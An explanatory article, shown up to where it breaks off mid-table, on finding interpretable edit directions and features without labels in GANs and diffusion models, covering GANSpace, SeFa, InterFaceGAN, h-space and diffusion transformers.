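# Finding interpretable features without labels in GANs and diffusion models

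## Image generators, directions and the search without labels

Unsupervised feature discovery in image generators is the search for controls that people can understand inside a neural network that makes pictures, without a list of what to look for. The network learns from photographs of faces, for example, without labels for smiles, age or head angle. Yet shifting its internal numbers in one way turns the head and leaves most of the picture unchanged, and shifting them in another way ages the face. Researchers have known of such controls since 2015. They studied them first in generative adversarial networks (GANs), and later in the diffusion models that replaced GANs as the leading image generators.

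### How the two kinds of generator work

A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, G, takes a vector of random numbers z, the latent code, and computes an image G(z) in a single pass. The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set rather than from G. Training alternates between adjusting D to classify real and generated images correctly and adjusting G so that D makes more mistakes. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, this process has one optimum, where generated images follow the same distribution as the training images and D outputs 1/2 for every image. The training objective has no terms for attributes such as smiles or lighting, so any structure in the space of latent codes is a by-product of mapping a simple distribution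 of random vectors to images as varied as the training set.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that first made such models competitive with GANs. Training takes a clean image x₀, picks a step t at random between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, and aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With Ho and colleagues' schedule, the image and the noise have equal weight at around step 260, and by step 1,000 the image's weight is below one percent. The network estimates ε from xₜ and t, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. Generation starts from pure noise, subtracts a scaled portion of the noise that the network predicts, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats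 until an image remains. Each repetition is a denoising step. They used 1,000 steps; the review *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) gives the usual number as tens to hundreds, compared with a single pass for a GAN.

Diffusion became the dominant approach despite that drawback. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) credits its stable training, which scaled easily to images from the whole web, and the ease of adding text prompts. Many top systems have since moved to rectified flow and flow matching, according to *Image Generation Models* (2026). These close relatives of diffusion learn a nearly straight path from noise to image, so they need fewer steps. One example is the FLUX.2 family, which Black Forest Labs launched in late 2025. It pairs a rectified flow transformer with a language model that interprets the prompt, according to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs launches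 Flux 2 with a new multi-reference feature*.

In a GAN, one compact code, often of 100 to 512 numbers, fixes the content of the image before the network runs, so the code is an obvious place to look for controls. A diffusion model starts from noise as large as its output and runs the same network repeatedly, so it has no equally obvious place to look. Researchers therefore developed the basic ideas on GANs.

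### Editing by adding a vector

Adding αn to a latent code z edits the generated image, changing it from G(z) to G(z + αn). The vector n, which has the same dimension as z, is the direction of the edit, and the number α is its strength. A negative α changes the image in the opposite direction.

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) gave the classic demonstration. Earlier work on language had shown that taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Radford and colleagues tried the same arithmetic on a GAN trained on about 350,000 cropped faces. They averaged the latent codes of three generated images of men with glasses, subtracted the average for three men without glasses, and added the average for three women without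 glasses. The generator turned the resulting code into an image of a woman with glasses. In the notation above, n is the difference between the two averages for men, z is the average for the women, and α is 1.

The results were unstable with only one example per group, presumably because a single code also carries the hair, lighting and expression of its own image, and averaging several codes cancels some of that out. The same arithmetic on raw pixels gave only a blur of overlapping faces, so the linear structure is in the latent space and not in the pictures. Radford and colleagues also built a "turn" vector from averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right. Adding it in small steps to the codes of random faces rotated their heads. This is the stronger of the two results, since those faces had played no part in making the vector. However, all of the evidence was a handful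 of pictures, and the researchers did not measure how often the edit worked.

### Directions from labels

Somebody had to pick out the men with glasses. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, handed that job to a classifier, a second network that scores a photograph for given attributes. They trained it on a public set of annotated celebrity photographs to recognise smile, age, gender, eyeglasses and head pose. Then, for each attribute, they

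1. generated 500,000 faces from random latent codes and scored every one;
2. kept the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers, since the classifier is unreliable on doubtful cases such as middle-aged faces;
3. fitted a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line across a sheet of paper, that separates the codes of the two groups;
4. took the hyperplane's normal, the unit vector at right angles to it, as the direction n.

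Step 4 is based on the idea that the attribute's score grows in proportion to nᵀz, the signed distance of the code from the hyperplane. Adding αn changes that distance by exactly α and leaves the parts of the code perpendicular to n unchanged. On PGGAN, a face generator of the time, the hyperplanes correctly classified more than 95 percent of held-out clear cases and more than 75 percent of the remaining 480,000 faces. A flat boundary therefore describes these attributes well, though not perfectly. It was also useful for editing, within limits. Almost every random code of 512 numbers lies within five units of any such hyperplane, and when Shen and colleagues moved codes much further than that, the face stopped resembling the same person.

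Moving along the age direction also tended to make the face male. A direction like this, which changes several attributes at once, is called entangled, while a disentangled direction changes only one. The entanglement here comes largely from the training photographs, in which age, gender and eyeglasses are correlated, with older men more likely to wear glasses. The generated faces closely reproduced those correlations. If the normals n₁ (age) and n₂ (gender) are not at right angles in latent space, a step along n₁ is also a partial step along n₂. Subtracting the shared part gives the direction n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂, which ages the face and mostly leaves gender unchanged.

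How much an edit to one attribute changes another depends on how steeply each attribute responds, as well as on the angle between their directions. The angle is the same whichever direction comes first, but in PGGAN a step toward eyeglasses raised the age score a great deal, while a step toward old age hardly affected eyeglasses. The remedy also protects only attributes with a known direction. In one edit that added glasses while holding age and gender fixed, hair bled into the background, and Shen and colleagues suggested training a background predictor to supply the missing direction.

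### Directions from zooms and shifts

Some edits need no classifier, because ordinary image software can perform them. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, generated an image, zoomed into it by cropping and enlarging, and used the result as the target. They then looked for one vector w that makes G(z + αw) match the edited image as closely as possible, on average over 20,000 latent codes and many strengths α:

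w* = argmin over w of the average of L( G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α) )

where L measures the difference between two images. This is self-supervision: the training target comes from the data by an automatic rule. The same procedure gave directions for shifting, rotating and recolouring. Where a shift exposed an empty strip, they left the strip out of the comparison, and the generator filled it plausibly, with sky above a daisy that had moved down and grass below one that had moved up.

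Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, found similar directions with a different method. Shifting an image is easier than measuring where the object in it is, so they shift an image in about ten small steps and search for a latent code that reproduces each shifted version. They then fit a direction in latent space so that a code's position along it predicts the size of the shift. The small steps are necessary because a direct search for the code of a heavily shifted image converges badly. Directions fitted on ten object categories also controlled position and size in ten others.

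How much such a direction can change an image depends partly on the training photographs. Jahanian and colleagues could turn a red sports car blue but could not recolour a fire engine, and when they zoomed in on a Persian cat, it stopped getting larger partway through. Across image categories, the more an attribute varied in the photographs, the more the direction could change it, with correlations from 0.28 for horizontal shifts to 0.59 for brightness. These correlations are moderate, so variety in the data explains only some of the limits.

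### What "without labels" means

Both approaches find only attributes that someone has chosen in advance. A classifier needs a named attribute and annotated examples, and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, points out that a generator trained on cats or anime characters needs new annotations. Self-supervision needs an edit that a few lines of code can perform, so it works for zooming but not for ageing. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, criticised earlier work mainly for finding only the attributes researchers expected. Their search had no target attributes, and it found a direction that removes the background behind an object.

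A search without labels chooses directions without human annotations, trained attribute classifiers or target edits. The generator itself may still have been trained with labels. BigGAN, which several of these methods used, was trained with labels for 1,000 object categories. People usually look at the directions and name them after the search, when there are perhaps a few hundred candidates to judge. Voynov and Babenko asked eleven assessors whether each direction acted consistently across images and changed a single factor that was easy to interpret. Zhou listed both naming and evaluating such candidates among the unsolved problems.

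The candidates are either directions or features. A direction is a vector that one can add to any code or activation (the numbers that a network computes at a given layer). It does not by itself indicate whether an attribute is already present. A feature is a unit of a learned decomposition that is active on some inputs and inactive on others, and it has its own direction. For example, one can add a "beard" direction to any face, but a "beard" feature would also activate, with a definite strength, on faces that already have beards. Most GAN research focused on directions. Features came in with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a few active units out of many.

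Picking directions at random does not work. Voynov and Babenko showed that a random direction typically changes several properties of a handwritten digit at once. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found that small random steps inside a diffusion model barely altered a face, while large ones ruined it. A search without labels therefore needs another criterion for choosing directions. Researchers have tried large variance, strong effect on the output, effects that are easy to tell apart, and sparsity. The first two use a few ideas from linear algebra.

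The Jacobian of a function is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a shower with a hot tap and a cold tap, it has four entries, the effect of each tap on the temperature and on the flow. For a generator that turns a latent code of 100 numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, it has 100 columns of 12,288 entries each. Each column, viewed as an image, shows what changes when one number in the code increases slightly. The table is accurate only near the code where it is computed.

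Singular vectors identify the combinations of inputs that most affect the output. Stretching a rubber sheet turns a circle drawn on it into an ellipse. The first input singular vector lies along the diameter of the circle that became the ellipse's long axis, and the matching output vector lies along the long axis itself. For a generator's Jacobian, the first input singular vector is the direction in latent space in which a small step changes the image most. This change is usually measured as the total change in pixel values, so a slightly brighter background can count as a larger change than a smile.

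A principal component depends only on a set of vectors, not on any function. If we plot the height and arm span of a thousand people, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component runs along the cloud's length and corresponds to overall size. The second is perpendicular to it and separates people whose arms are long for their height from those whose arms are short. The method needs vectors that vary more in some directions than in others. A typical GAN draws its latent codes from a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction, so no axis stands out. Principal components become informative only after the network has transformed the codes in its internal layers.

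## The internal spaces that are searched

Before searching for features, researchers must choose which numbers inside the network to search. This choice affects what they can find, because an attribute that depends on one number in one part of the network can be spread over hundreds in another.

### The latent spaces of a GAN

The most obvious space to search is Z, the space of latent codes. The codes are usually drawn from a Gaussian with no preferred axis, so rotating them all in the same way leaves their distribution unchanged. Putting such a rotation in front of a trained generator gives a new generator that makes the same images with the same frequencies, although each number in its latent code has a different effect. The discriminator receives only images, so training doesn't favour either generator. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the coordinate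 axes of Z as equivalent to random directions. Z does contain directions for age and head pose, as Shen and colleagues' hyperplanes showed, but finding them takes information from the generator, because the distribution of codes contains no information about them.

StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for its realistic faces, has a second space. An eight-layer mapping network M turns z into a vector w of 512 numbers, and W is the space of these vectors. The image starts from a constant that is the same for every picture, and w enters at every layer:

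yᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ₋₁, w), with w = M(z)

Here yᵢ stands for the activations of layer i. Training shapes the distribution of w, which varies more along some directions than others, so principal component analysis can find the directions of greatest variation.

Each layer can also receive its own w. A StyleGAN2 that makes 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 18 layers, so the space of these separate inputs, called W+, has 9,216 adjustable numbers. Applying an entangled direction to only some layers is a simple way to reduce its unwanted effects. In Härkönen and colleagues' work, one direction in W turned the head and also changed the person's apparent gender. When they added it to the inputs of only the first three layers, the head still turned, but gender and identity changed less.

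BigGAN has no mapping network, but it feeds the same z into its later layers as well as the first. Härkönen and colleagues gave each layer its own copy of z and changed the copies separately, without retraining. Replacing z from the middle of the network onwards changed the style of the picture, and applying a direction only to certain layers controlled cloudiness, time of day or the lushness of foliage. They judged these inputs to be more entangled than StyleGAN's, because BigGAN was never trained with different codes at different layers. Some directions also had different effects in different object categories. For example, one that made images bluer produced winter in some categories and night in others.

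StyleGAN2 has an even finer space, which *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2021) calls StyleSpace. A layer's activations consist of channels, each a grid of numbers like a small greyscale image. Each layer multiplies its w by a learned matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one number per channel that scales that channel. StyleSpace is the space of all these numbers, and it has 9,088 dimensions in the 1,024-pixel model. Of these, 6,048 scale ordinary channels, and the other 3,040 belong to small layers that convert activations into colours.

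To compare the spaces, Wu and colleagues generated images from 500,000 random codes, scored them with attribute classifiers, and kept the clearest examples of 31 attributes. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the coordinates of each space. The disentanglement score is high if each coordinate is linked to at most one attribute, and the completeness score is high if each attribute is linked to at most one coordinate. Out of a maximum of 1, Z scored 0.31 for disentanglement and 0.21 for completeness, W scored 0.54 and 0.57, and StyleSpace scored 0.75 and 0.87. Both scores treat each coordinate separately, so a space scores lower if its clean directions run between the axes. Given the rotation argument, Z was almost bound to score poorly, and its low scores do not rule out clean directions. StyleSpace's high scores are more useful because they mean that a search can try one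 coordinate at a time.

In the face model, 1,871 of the 6,048 ordinary channels acted consistently on one region, most often clothes or hair. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring. Wu and colleagues found these channels by comparing each one's effect with region maps from a segmentation network. Such networks are trained on labelled images, so the search relied on labels. It is a little surprising that the edits work, because a single w of 512 numbers normally determines all 9,088 values, and changing one value alone gives a combination that the generator would not usually receive.

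### Why the starting noise is a poor handle

A diffusion model also has a random input, the starting noise x_T. DDIM, a deterministic version of sampling, adds no fresh noise between steps, so the starting noise completely determines the image. Running the steps in reverse recovers the starting noise for a given photograph almost exactly. Moving gradually from one starting noise to another also changes the image smoothly. In principle, then, x_T has the same role as z in a GAN.

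The starting noise of a diffusion model, x_T, is much harder to use. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels it has 196,608 numbers, drawn from the same kind of rotation-symmetric Gaussian as z. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) report in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that adjusting x_T until the image matches a text description distorts the image or makes the wrong change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, attribute the difficulty to a lack of high-level information in the noisy images. Haas and colleagues compared the starting noise with h-space, the internal space described below, by averaging the differences between smiling and unsmiling faces. A few labelled examples gave a good smile direction in h-space, but it took more than 200 to get a similar result with the starting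 noise.

Partly denoised images are more promising. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each channel of a partly denoised image as a matrix and slightly reduces its largest singular values. This changed gender or age when done around the middle of the denoising process, and makeup or face shape when done closer to the end. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) moves the partly denoised image along directions computed from the network's Jacobian. Both methods take more work than adding one fixed vector to every image.

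### Changing one part of the denoising step

Kwon and colleagues wanted an edit that they could apply at each denoising step. The deterministic step is

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · Pₜ + Dₜ

with

Pₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Dₜ = √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ε̂

where ε̂ is the network's estimate of the noise and aₜ sets the weight of the clean image at step t, as before. Pₜ is the predicted clean image, which comes from solving the mixing formula for x₀. Dₜ points back toward the noisy image, and it restores the amount of noise that belongs at step t − 1.

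The simplest edit adds a shift Δ to ε̂. This changes the first term of the sum by −√aₜ₋₁ · √(1 − aₜ) / √aₜ · Δ and the second by +√(1 − aₜ₋₁) · Δ. Since aₜ and aₜ₋₁ are almost equal, the two changes nearly cancel. At step 500 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, each change is about 0.96Δ in size, and about half a percent of Δ is left. Kwon and colleagues found that the final image was almost identical to the original.

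Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process or Asyrp, uses the shifted estimate in Pₜ and the original estimate in Dₜ:

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · Pₜ(ε̂ + Δ) + Dₜ(ε̂)

Now nothing cancels the change to the predicted clean image. But if the shift comes from an edit inside the network, each step needs two passes, one with the edit and one without.

Asyrp is helpful but not essential. Haas and colleagues applied their edits to both terms of the denoising step and got very similar results by making the edits stronger. The changes to the two terms partly cancel, but the remainder has the same sign at every step, so it probably adds up over hundreds of steps.

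### h-space

Asyrp alone did not give reusable directions. When Kwon and colleagues optimised a shift of ε̂ to make one face smile, the same shift distorted other faces. They got better results by shifting activations deeper in the network. The diffusion models of the time used a U-Net, whose first half reduces the image to a small grid with many channels and whose second half expands it again. Skip connections copy activations from layers in the first half to layers of the same size in the second. The narrowest layer, in the middle, has no skip connection. Its activations over all denoising steps make up h-space.

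In a typical model for images of 256 by 256 pixels, this layer is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 channels. That makes 32,768 numbers at each step, a sixth as many as the image has. Over 1,000 steps, h-space has about 33 million numbers, far more than the image.

Kwon and colleagues also tried the other layers. Edits to the first six layers hardly changed the image, and edits to layers after the ninth left severe artefacts. Edits to the layers directly before and after the narrowest one worked, but good settings for them were difficult to find.

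To find a shift Δh, they used CLIP, a network that measures how well images match text, with pairs of descriptions such as "face" and "smiling face". Later searches without labels kept the space and replaced this part of the method. They could do so because h-space has several convenient properties:

- The same Δh has the same effect on different images.
- Scaling Δh scales the change, and a negative scale reverses it, even though training used only positive ones.
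- Adding the shifts for several attributes changes them all.
- A single Δh, averaged over 20 images and all the edited steps, works almost as well as a separate one for each image and step.

The evidence for these properties is mostly example images, and the last property has limits. An averaged shift sometimes altered details such as hair and was less reliable for styles outside the training photographs, such as Pixar animation. Kwon and colleagues edit only during the early denoising steps, roughly the first half for a smile. Larger changes need more steps, and the shifts at individual steps differ more from the average as denoising continues.

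Zhang and colleagues point out that h-space has a practical disadvantage because its distribution is unknown. A search of a GAN's latent codes can use their known distribution to keep edited codes within the normal range, but a search of h-space needs some other way to avoid shifts that ruin the image.

### Swapping and adding activations

Haas and colleagues tested how much h-space determines about an image. They generated two faces and swapped their h-space activations at every step, while keeping each image's starting noise and the noise added during generation. High-level content such as gender moved to the other image, but each image kept its own background.

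Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, did a similar experiment and produced an image with the person from one source image and the colours and background of the other. They attribute the preserved colours and background to other parts of the network, such as the skip connections. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) also notes that some information in a U-Net never passes through the narrow layer. The noisy image xₜ also enters the formula for Pₜ directly, so the swap does not isolate the contribution of the skip connections. Either way, h-space does not fully describe the image, unlike a GAN's latent code. This fits Kwon and colleagues' observation that their edits rarely changed the overall style or the objects around the main subject.

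Completely replacing one image's h-space activations with another's also damaged the images badly in Jeong and colleagues' experiment. They found that the size of the h-space activations correlates with the size of the skip-connection activations in the same image, but not when the two come from different images. Blending the two images' h-space activations while keeping the original size reduced the damage. Small shifts disturb this relationship much less than a full replacement does, which may be why simple addition works so well.

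Haas and colleagues did this addition the same way Radford and colleagues had with GANs. They subtracted the h-space activations for an unsmiling face from those for a smiling one, then added a fifth of the difference to the activations for a third face, which made it smile. Unlike a direction in Z, this difference has a separate part for each denoising step.

These experiments used models that work directly on pixels. Latent diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, denoise a smaller, compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. People often call that compressed image the "latent space", but h-space is still the narrowest layer of the U-Net. Kwon and colleagues left open whether h-space would have the same meaning in latent diffusion models. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) gives some evidence that it remains useful. In one such model, the h-space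 activations of paintings formed separate clusters by artist at all four noise levels examined. So h-space can carry information about style, even though the early edits mostly changed the main subject.

### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image generators have no h-space because they have no narrow layer. A diffusion transformer, for example, is a chain of blocks that all work at the same size. In a small experiment, Tian, Tu and colleagues found that a U-Net-shaped transformer performed only slightly better than one with this layout.

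*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) describes the layout of one example, FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, the model has 1,024 image tokens, each a vector for one patch of the compressed image, and 512 text tokens for the prompt. The first 19 blocks are "double-stream", meaning that they process image and text tokens with separate weights and exchange information between the two only through shared attention. The next 38 blocks are "single-stream" and process all the tokens together.

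The space to search is now the residual stream, the running vector for each token. In a double-stream block, an attention sublayer first combines information from different tokens, and another sublayer, the MLP, then processes each token on its own. Both add their output to the running vector instead of replacing it. After any number of blocks, a token's vector is therefore

r = r₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

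where r₀ is the token's initial vector and each u is the output of one sublayer, scaled by a factor that depends on the denoising step. A vector added at one block stays in this sum, so it can affect all the later blocks.

Searching a transformer involves more choices than searching h-space. Researchers have to pick a block, choose between image and text tokens, and decide whether to edit every position or only some. They also have to account for the denoising steps, since the activations change as the image becomes clearer. Mazur and colleagues gave their sparse networks the current step as an extra input. Without it, the networks for the text tokens had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Each feature still has a single vector for all images and positions, and only its strength varies.

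The table compares the spaces. The sizes are those of the models described above.

| Space | Dimension | Does one vector serve all images? | Does it vary over denoising steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Often 100 to 512 | Mostly, but often entangled | No, a GAN has a single pass |
| W | 512 | Mostly, with less entanglement than Z | No, single pass |
| W+ (separate w for each layer) | 9,216 | Mostly, and limiting the layers can reduce entanglement | No, single pass |
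| StyleSpace | 9,088 | Yes, for many single channels | No, single pass |
| BigGAN's layer inputs | One copy of z per layer | Partly, as some effects depend on the category | No, single pass |
| Starting noise x_T | 196,608 | Poorly | No, chosen once at the start |
| h-space | 32,768 per step | Yes, most reliably for attributes found in the training images | Yes, but one averaged vector often works |
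| Residual stream of FLUX.1 | 1,536 token vectors after each double-stream block | Yes for a learned feature, with varying strength | Yes |

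## Principal components of activations and of weights

The simplest way to pick directions without labels is to look for large variation. If a network's activations vary much more along one axis than along others, that axis may correspond to something that varies a lot in the images, such as the angle of a head. One method computes principal components from a large sample of activations, and another computes directions from the network's weights, without generating any images. In some GANs the two methods give the same directions.

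### Principal components in W

GANSpace, the method of Härkönen and colleagues, is short enough to state in full. For StyleGAN, they

1. draw a million random codes z and compute w = M(z) for each;
2. compute the principal components v₀, v₁, …, v₅₁₁ of these vectors, in order of decreasing variance;
3. edit an image by replacing its w with w + x₀v₀ + x₁v₁ + …, where the numbers x are sliders that start at zero;
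4. watch what each slider does and name the useful ones.

The computation takes about two minutes on a fast desktop computer. In the face model, v₀ mainly changes apparent gender, and v₁ mixes gender with head rotation. In every model tested, only about the first 20 components made large changes to viewpoint or layout. Later ones changed the object's appearance, the background and small details. The first 100 components of the face model account for 85 percent of the variance. Keeping only those 100 preserves nearly all of a face, and the other 412 make small adjustments to shape and tone.

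In W, the values along each component form a single peak, close to a Gaussian, rather than separate clusters for, say, faces with and without eyeglasses. Different components are also almost independent. Their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about another, was at most 0.3 bits, while a single coordinate had an entropy of 7 to 9 bits. This makes it reasonable to change one component at a time, since an unusual value on one is compatible with ordinary values on the rest.

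Härkönen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the components matters, using a StyleGAN2 trained on cats. They fixed the first 8 of the 512 principal coordinates and randomised the other 504. The cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant, while its appearance and the background changed. Randomising the first 8 and fixing the rest did the opposite. When they repeated the test with randomly chosen axes, fixing 8 coordinates let almost everything change, and randomising 8 changed almost nothing.

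The random axes were bound to have a weak effect, because 8 random axes out of 512 carry on average 1.6 percent of the variance, while the first 8 principal components carry more than any other 8 perpendicular axes could. The difference in variance doesn't explain why the high-variance coordinates control pose but not colour, which makes that the more informative part of the result. The separation is less clean in models trained on carefully aligned photographs, where the first few components often change style or identity as well as geometry.

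### Editing only some layers

Limiting v₁ to the first three layers reduces its effect on gender because each layer receives w through its own learned matrix. The early layers work on very coarse grids, which are enough to set a head's position and angle. Later layers add finer details, including many that people use to judge gender. Leaving the inputs to those later layers unchanged therefore removes most of v₁'s effect on these details.

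Applying other components to only some of the layers also narrows their effects. v₄ changes lighting together with age and hairstyle, but it changes mostly the lighting when applied only from the sixth layer onwards. v₁₀ controls hair colour when applied only to the eighth and ninth layers, and v₁₁ controls the height of the hair above the forehead when applied only to the first five.

This flexibility makes the evidence harder to interpret. With 18 layers there are 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so 512 components give 87,552 candidate edits, and people chose the good ones by eye. A conference reviewer of Härkönen and colleagues' paper objected that the clean edits might result more from the choice of layers than from the principal components. The reviewer asked for a comparison with random directions, or with the plain coordinate axes of W, under the same layer restrictions.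 The reply to reviewers didn't include this comparison, and two of the other three reviewers then raised the same concern. The cat experiment doesn't resolve it, because that experiment compares groups of eight coordinates and doesn't restrict the layers. Wu and colleagues' later success with single StyleSpace channels gives the objection some support, since those edits don't use principal components.

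### Carrying components back to z in BigGAN

BigGAN has no W, and its latent codes vary equally in every direction. The first place where some axes stand out is the output of the first linear layer, y = Az + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights and b a constant vector. Principal components of y are easy to compute, but they have the dimension of y and cannot be added to z. Härkönen and colleagues therefore need an extra step. They

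1. draw random codes zⱼ and compute yⱼ for each;
2. find the principal components pₖ of the yⱼ, and each sample's coordinate along them, xⱼₖ = pₖᵀ(yⱼ − μ), where μ is the average of y;
3. find, for each component, the vector uₖ in latent space that best reproduces the codes from that coordinate:

uₖ = argmin over u of Σⱼ ‖u·xⱼₖ − zⱼ‖²

Step 3 uses ordinary least squares to find the direction uₖ in z that accompanies an increase in the k-th coordinate. The edited code is then z + αuₖ. Components from the first layer gave more useful controls than those from deeper layers, and they transferred well between object categories. For example, component 6, computed on pictures of huskies, controlled zoom in every category tested.

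### Directions from the weights alone

Shen and Zhou (2021), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, did away with the sampling. Their method, SeFa, starts from the same first layer. Adding αn to the code changes its output to

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The change, αAn, is the same for every z. If An is zero, the edit has no effect on y. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the unit vector with the largest effect:

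n* = argmax of ‖An‖², subject to nᵀn = 1

To solve this, write ‖An‖² as nᵀAᵀAn, subtract λ(nᵀn − 1) to enforce the constraint, and set the derivative with respect to n to zero. The result is

AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA, a vector that this matrix scales without turning. Multiplying both sides of AᵀAn = λn by nᵀ gives ‖An‖² = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the rest rank in order of their eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are also the right singular vectors of A.

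If A = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], then AᵀA = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], which has eigenvalues 9 and 1. A stretches the unit eigenvector for 9, (1, 1)/√2, to length 3, and leaves the one for 1, (1, −1)/√2, at length 1. A unit step along the first coordinate axis becomes (2, 1), which has length 2.24. For a step of fixed length, y therefore changes most when both numbers in the code rise by the same amount, and least when one rises and the other falls by the same amount.

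Shen and Zhou extend the objective to k directions by summing ‖Anᵢ‖² over them. This sum would be largest for k copies of the same vector, so they keep the directions distinct by taking different eigenvectors of AᵀA. These are perpendicular because AᵀA is symmetric.

For StyleGAN, A is the matrix that converts w into the numbers that scale a layer's channels. Stacking the matrices of several layers gives directions for that group of layers. In a model of cars, directions for the early layers changed rotation, those for the middle layers changed shape, and those for the late layers changed colour. For each group of layers in five models, ten annotators judged which of the top 50 directions obviously changed the content and which were meaningful. In the first two layers, only 9 to 15 of the 50 passed either test.

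Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, found the same singular vectors and applied them separately at each level where z enters BigGAN. Their calculation took 327 milliseconds for a large BigGAN, compared with the 14 hours they measured for GANSpace. Härkönen and colleagues report that GANSpace took about an hour and a half for a similar model on their own computer. Both weight-based methods ignore everything after the layer they decompose. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2022) criticise such methods for leaving out the convolutional layers, which do most of the image processing, and propose a decomposition that includes them.

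### When the two methods agree

GANSpace is a statistical procedure and SeFa an algebraic one, but they give the same directions when applied to a linear first layer with Gaussian codes. The proof takes a few lines.

Let nₖ be the input singular vectors of A, pₖ the output singular vectors and σₖ the amounts of stretching, so that Anₖ = σₖpₖ. The codes have unit variance in every direction, so the covariance matrix of y = Az + b is AAᵀ. Its eigenvectors are the pₖ, with eigenvalues σₖ². The principal components of y are therefore the output singular vectors of A. The coordinate of a sample along the k-th one is

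xₖ = pₖᵀAz = σₖ · nₖᵀz

With many samples, the least-squares step gives the average of xₖz divided by the average of xₖ². The first average is σₖnₖ and the second is σₖ², so

uₖ = σₖnₖ / σₖ² = nₖ / σₖ

This vector points along SeFa's k-th direction, nₖ, and differs from it only in length. The difference disappears if sliders are measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation of xₖ is σₖ, so one slider unit moves z by σₖ · nₖ/σₖ = nₖ, which has length 1. In the example above, the coordinate of y along its first principal component has a standard deviation of 3, so least squares gives a third of (1, 1)/√2.

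Zhang and Schomaker (2022), in *OptGAN*, found this agreement in practice when they applied GANSpace, SeFa and ordinary principal component analysis of the weights to a text-to-image GAN. With 10,000 samples for GANSpace, the leading directions were almost identical, except that some pointed the opposite way. They also note that people usually normalise A before applying SeFa. If this rescales the rows of A by different amounts, it changes the eigenvectors, and the agreement with GANSpace is then only approximate.

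The GANSpace directions that Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues computed for BigGAN were not perpendicular, and many had repetitive effects, which seems to contradict the proof. Over the first 50 directions, their own method's directions changed the image 64 percent more on average than GANSpace's, according to a standard measure of perceptual difference. Sampling error is an unlikely cause of the contradiction, because with the million samples that Härkönen and colleagues used, the error of the least-squares step is only about one percent of a direction's length. A difference in the layers compared is more likely, since Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues describe GANSpace as working on "deep features", and the proof no longer applies after a nonlinear layer.

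GANSpace and SeFa also disagree in StyleGAN's W, for a more basic reason. The mapping network produces w, whose covariance matrix C is not the identity. GANSpace takes the eigenvectors of C, and SeFa takes those of AᵀA. C describes only how w varies, while A describes only what the generator does with w. If w varies most along its first coordinate axis and A is the matrix from the example, GANSpace puts (1, 0) first and SeFa puts (1, 1)/√2 first.

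Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on faces. Users preferred SeFa's edits in 59 percent of cases, and its average effect on the intended attributes was 0.38, compared with 0.33 for GANSpace. Image quality was about the same. This is a modest advantage, measured by the people who proposed SeFa, and it doesn't show that weights are a better source of directions in general.

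### Comparison with labelled directions

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN, a method by Shen and colleagues that uses labels. They moved 2,000 faces from PGGAN along each direction and used a trained classifier to measure the change in five attributes. The table gives the change in the intended attribute and the largest change in any other.

| Direction | Labelled: intended | Labelled: largest side effect | SeFa: intended | SeFa: largest side effect |
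|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.53 | −0.09 (age) | 0.51 | −0.11 (gender) |
| Gender | 0.59 | 0.20 (age) | 0.55 | 0.46 (age) |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.35 (gender) | 0.34 | −0.25 (gender) |
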